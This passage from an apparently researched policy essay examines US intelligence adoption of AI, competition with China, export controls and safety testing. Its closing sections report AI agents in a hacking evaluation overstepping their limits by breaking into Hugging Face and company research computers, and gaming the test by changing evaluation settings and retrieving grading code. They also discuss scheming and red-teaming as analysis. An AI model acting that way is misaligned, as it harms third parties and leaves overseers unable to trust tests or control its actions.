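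The companies reported their findings to the government, and on 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to the newer standards. According to a summary on the news site Digg, The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI neither mentioned such a request nor announced a pause. They said slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

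A pause has some merit, because every further discovery is one more secret that a foreign service could steal before banks and governments have replaced their old encryption. But the companies are probably right that a pause in two American laboratories would not gain much time. If Chinese models trail by about seven months here too, they could find the same weaknesses around the middle of 2027, just as Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting themselves. Less prepared organisations will take longer. Continuing to look for weaknesses while restricting the results seems a reasonable compromise, provided the companies can keep the results secret.

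The government and the companies have kept cooperating in public. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Clayton, in a statement issued alongside the companies' own, called their cooperation with the government essential to national security. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses, and would probably not have announced them if it had. If it did not know, private companies had overtaken it in the field where it has the most expertise, much as the task force feared. Buying AI faster would not have prevented that, because the models used to find the weaknesses were not for sale. The agency learned of the findings because the companies chose to report them.

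## Whether competition with China makes AI less safe

Competition with China gives the companies that build AI and the agencies that use it a reason to be less careful. The task force saw part of this danger. It wanted the agencies to test AI thoroughly while adopting it faster, but its plans for faster adoption were much more detailed than its plans for testing.

### The task force's safety proposals

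In its CSIS report, the task force wrote that the urgency to adopt AI "cannot come at the expense of" rigorous security standards and testing. Its main proposal was a national red-teaming centre, which the DNI's office would set up with the Defense Department. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The centre would be independent and employ country experts as well as engineers, so that a mock Chinese attack would resemble a real one. The task force pointed out that an enemy may not need to break in, because analysts will stop using their AI if the enemy convinces them it is compromised.

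The task force wanted agencies to monitor each system's performance continuously once it was in use, and to retrain it when its results got worse. Software trained to recognise vehicles in summer photographs, for example, may do worse in snow, and the decline may go unnoticed.

The task force also wanted common standards for explainability, meaning how well people can tell why a system gave a particular answer. Analysts have to set out their evidence and assumptions, so the task force conceded that they might be unable to use findings from an opaque system. The standards would cover which algorithms suit which work. Agencies would also borrow ideas from industry, such as model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits.

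Bias can enter when analysts frame a question, choose the data or label it. The task force proposed a working group on how to reduce bias and report it to readers. It wanted analysts and data scientists to stay involved wherever AI informs critical decisions, but only until users had verified that they could trust the model. Even so, it insisted that AI should not replace analysts' judgement.

The civil liberties problem was that agencies searching public data would pick up information about Americans. The task force thought the existing rules suited narrow, targeted searches but not the broad ones AI makes possible. It asked the DNI's civil liberties office to find ways for agencies to use such data, and to identify which rules needed updating, while respecting individual rights. Those updates could either loosen or tighten the rules.

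These are sensible proposals, but none of them made the task force's list of top recommendations. The red-teaming centre could find flaws in a system but had no power to block its use. The task force also wanted agencies to give users early prototypes. This is safe as long as nobody relies on a prototype for real decisions, but the task force did not say how agencies should ensure that.

The task force did not consider AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. It came closest when it warned that a system in operation can drift, show bias or produce "unexpected outputs". Leaving this out was reasonable in 2020 for software that sorts photographs, but it is a serious gap for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

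### American AI strategy since 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021, two months after the task force's report. The two groups agreed on a lot, but they were not independent. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists Jason Matheny, who also sat on the task force, as a commissioner. Another commissioner, Christopher Darby, ran In-Q-Tel, the fund where O'Sullivan is a trustee. The task force also took one of its definitions of AI from the commission and endorsed the commission's plan for a committee to coordinate technology between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

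The commission used stronger language about China. Its leaders wrote, "We must win the AI competition" (Schmidt and Work, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*), and they wanted the military and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also called it a competition over values, because China was using AI for repression and surveillance. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, intelligence would gain more from rapid adoption of AI than any other national security mission.

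Yet the commission went further than the task force on safety. In NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, it wrote that the usual ways of testing software could not provide "justified confidence" in AI and that the government needed an entirely new kind of testing. It wanted a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security. It argued that testing helps adoption because leaders won't adopt unpredictable systems and Congress won't fund them.

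Defense One (2021) reported that the commission also recommended talks with Russia and China on preventing crises from escalating, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to the South China Morning Post, the commission thought the United States could compete with China "without ending collaborative AI research". The task force's only foreign partners were allies.

The commission could only advise, and it closed in October 2021. President Biden set policy three years later in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. He directed agencies to use AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, according to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. A companion framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely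 on AI without warning readers.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, but it called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models. It also called for regular comparisons of AI adoption by American and rival security agencies, which is close to what the task force wanted in 2021.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the earlier memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from caution to speed. NSPM-11 also prohibits vendors from disabling systems that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster,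 protect models from China*. A week after the signing, the Commerce Department itself interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models.

The agencies still have to follow rules on AI. Mondaq reported that NSPM-11 orders the government to issue new policy on how national security systems use AI. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed. NSPM-11 is now the governing memorandum, and the Action Plan appears to remain in effect. Both are closer to what the task force wanted on speed than on testing, though the Action Plan contains some of each.

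### The case against racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how rivalry can make even a careful developer take risks. In their model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

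A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Winning is worth more to the follower whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader loses the race if it chooses more safety than that. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40 per cent.

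Talking about an AI race may increase hostility between the two countries. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners. If officials believe the other side will do anything to win, they will suspect any agreement it offers. The two researchers wanted people to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

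Rivals also tend to exaggerate each other's aims. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence for claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Chan's testimony that Beijing cares more about using AI across the economy is consistent with this.

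Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made the criticism that applies most directly to intelligence agencies. In *Killer Apps* (2019), he argued that the greatest danger for a country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind.

### The case for keeping a lead

Schmidt and Work responded to this kind of worry by arguing that the United States cannot defend itself against AI-enabled attacks without AI of its own. A country that waits for perfectly safe tools may be attacked by a rival using imperfect ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make AI safe, but that if China were only weeks behind, they could not stop to fix a problem without risking that lead.

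The model supports both sides. Safety is Δ/*e*, so it increases with the lead and decreases with enmity. If American developers slowed down alone and lost their lead, the model predicts that AI would be less safe. But if they gained their lead through measures that made China more hostile, some or all of the benefit would disappear.

The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety. American models were still ahead in 2026, yet Trump replaced NSM-25 with a memorandum that puts speed first. That memorandum is about using AI rather than building it, so it isn't a direct test of the argument. Still, examples of the American government using its lead to slow down are hard to find.

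### Building AI and adopting it

The model describes a race to build AI in which the winner takes everything, while the 2021 report is about adopting AI. If a Chinese intelligence service gets a better translation tool six months before the CIA, it has an advantage for six months, and the CIA can still catch up. A bad tool also misinforms the government that bought it, so an agency that rushes suffers much of the harm itself. Both are reasons for an agency to take fewer risks than a company that hopes to build the first superhuman AI.

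Scharre's criticism applies to the report, because haste can make deployment unsafe even when nobody can win permanently. The task force partly addressed this by asking for testing. But it also wrote that whoever adapts fastest would gain the advantage, which gives officials who believe it a reason to shorten the tests.

The task force may also have overestimated China, since it judged the country largely by Beijing's plans. The extra intelligence on foreign technology that it asked for could help correct this, much as satellites ended the belief in a missile gap. But better information could also increase the risk, because Armstrong and his colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities.

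The loss of agreements matters less in intelligence work. Neither government could check whether the other's analysts use AI to summarise intercepted messages, so a treaty against it would be nearly worthless. Rivalry has not prevented agreement where it is more practical. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Chip controls

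The task force thought export controls, like classification, were "ill-suited" to preserving an advantage in AI because such technologies are "born open". This fairly describes algorithms, which researchers often publish, but not chips. According to Schmidt and Work, a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

Two months later, NSCAI came to a different conclusion in *Chapter 14*. It called existing export controls "imperfect instruments" but thought well-designed ones could slow a competitor for a long time. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips.

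American policy followed the commission. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. According to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), the Commerce Department added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers in December 2024. It also restricted China's access to the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and extended its controls to more foreign goods made with American technology. Trump relaxed the policy a year later by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

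There is good evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Consistent with his account, China is short of computing power, and its models appeared to be falling further behind in late 2026.

The controls have also encouraged China to make its own equipment. According to CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, they "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American machines with domestic or other foreign ones. American manufacturers lose revenue they would have spent on research. But China might have replaced American machines even without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking machines with the machines for making solar cells, which the United States never controlled. China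 now dominates the solar equipment industry, though the main difference is that chipmaking machines are much more complex. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that free trade would have kept China dependent on American machines, but the controls may still have sped up their replacement.

The task force was probably wrong about chips. Its doubts are more justified for intelligence work, because an intelligence service needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than a company needs to train one. The controls are therefore likely to slow Chinese AI companies more than Chinese spies.

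### The Minab school strike

The most serious warning about speed came from the 2026 war with Iran. American forces used Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and select targets. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

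Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

It is therefore too early to call Minab an AI failure. Targeting mistakes can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps and picked the wrong building, and the attack went ahead despite an intelligence officer's doubts. Minab is also not clearly a case of hasty adoption, since the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017.

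But if the officials are right about the outdated intelligence, the case concerns intelligence agencies directly. The thousand targets of the war's first day amount to one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of them weeks earlier, and many people can review targets at once, so we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on the school. But it suggests how hard it would be to recheck every old record. The task force wanted AI to save analysts time. Whether that reduces mistakes depends on whether they use the time to check more or produce more.

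### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

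According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate.

The task force left out this kind of danger. No foreign service had poisoned the data or hacked the agents, so a red-teaming centre that only imitated Chinese attackers might have missed the problem. The agents also interfered with the test, and an agency can't rely on a test that the system can change.

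The evidence about intelligence agencies is indirect. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so they were more likely to break into things than a system that summarises reports. It is also unclear whether competition with China affected OpenAI's safeguards, since the company has many American rivals. But an intelligence agency may well want agents that can hack, and it would run them near secrets more valuable than grading code.

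The task force had criticised the agencies' habit of protecting networks by isolating them, because isolation keeps AI away from useful data. That criticism looks weaker after the break-in, since separate networks would limit how far a misbehaving agent could get. However, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, recommends testing national security systems for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model might pass by hiding its intentions, so Apollo would also test whether the safeguards could contain a model whose scheming went undetected. An agency could fairly easily add such tests to the work of the task force's red-teaming centre, but it would be harder to give the centre authority to delay a system that officials believe they need to keep up with China.
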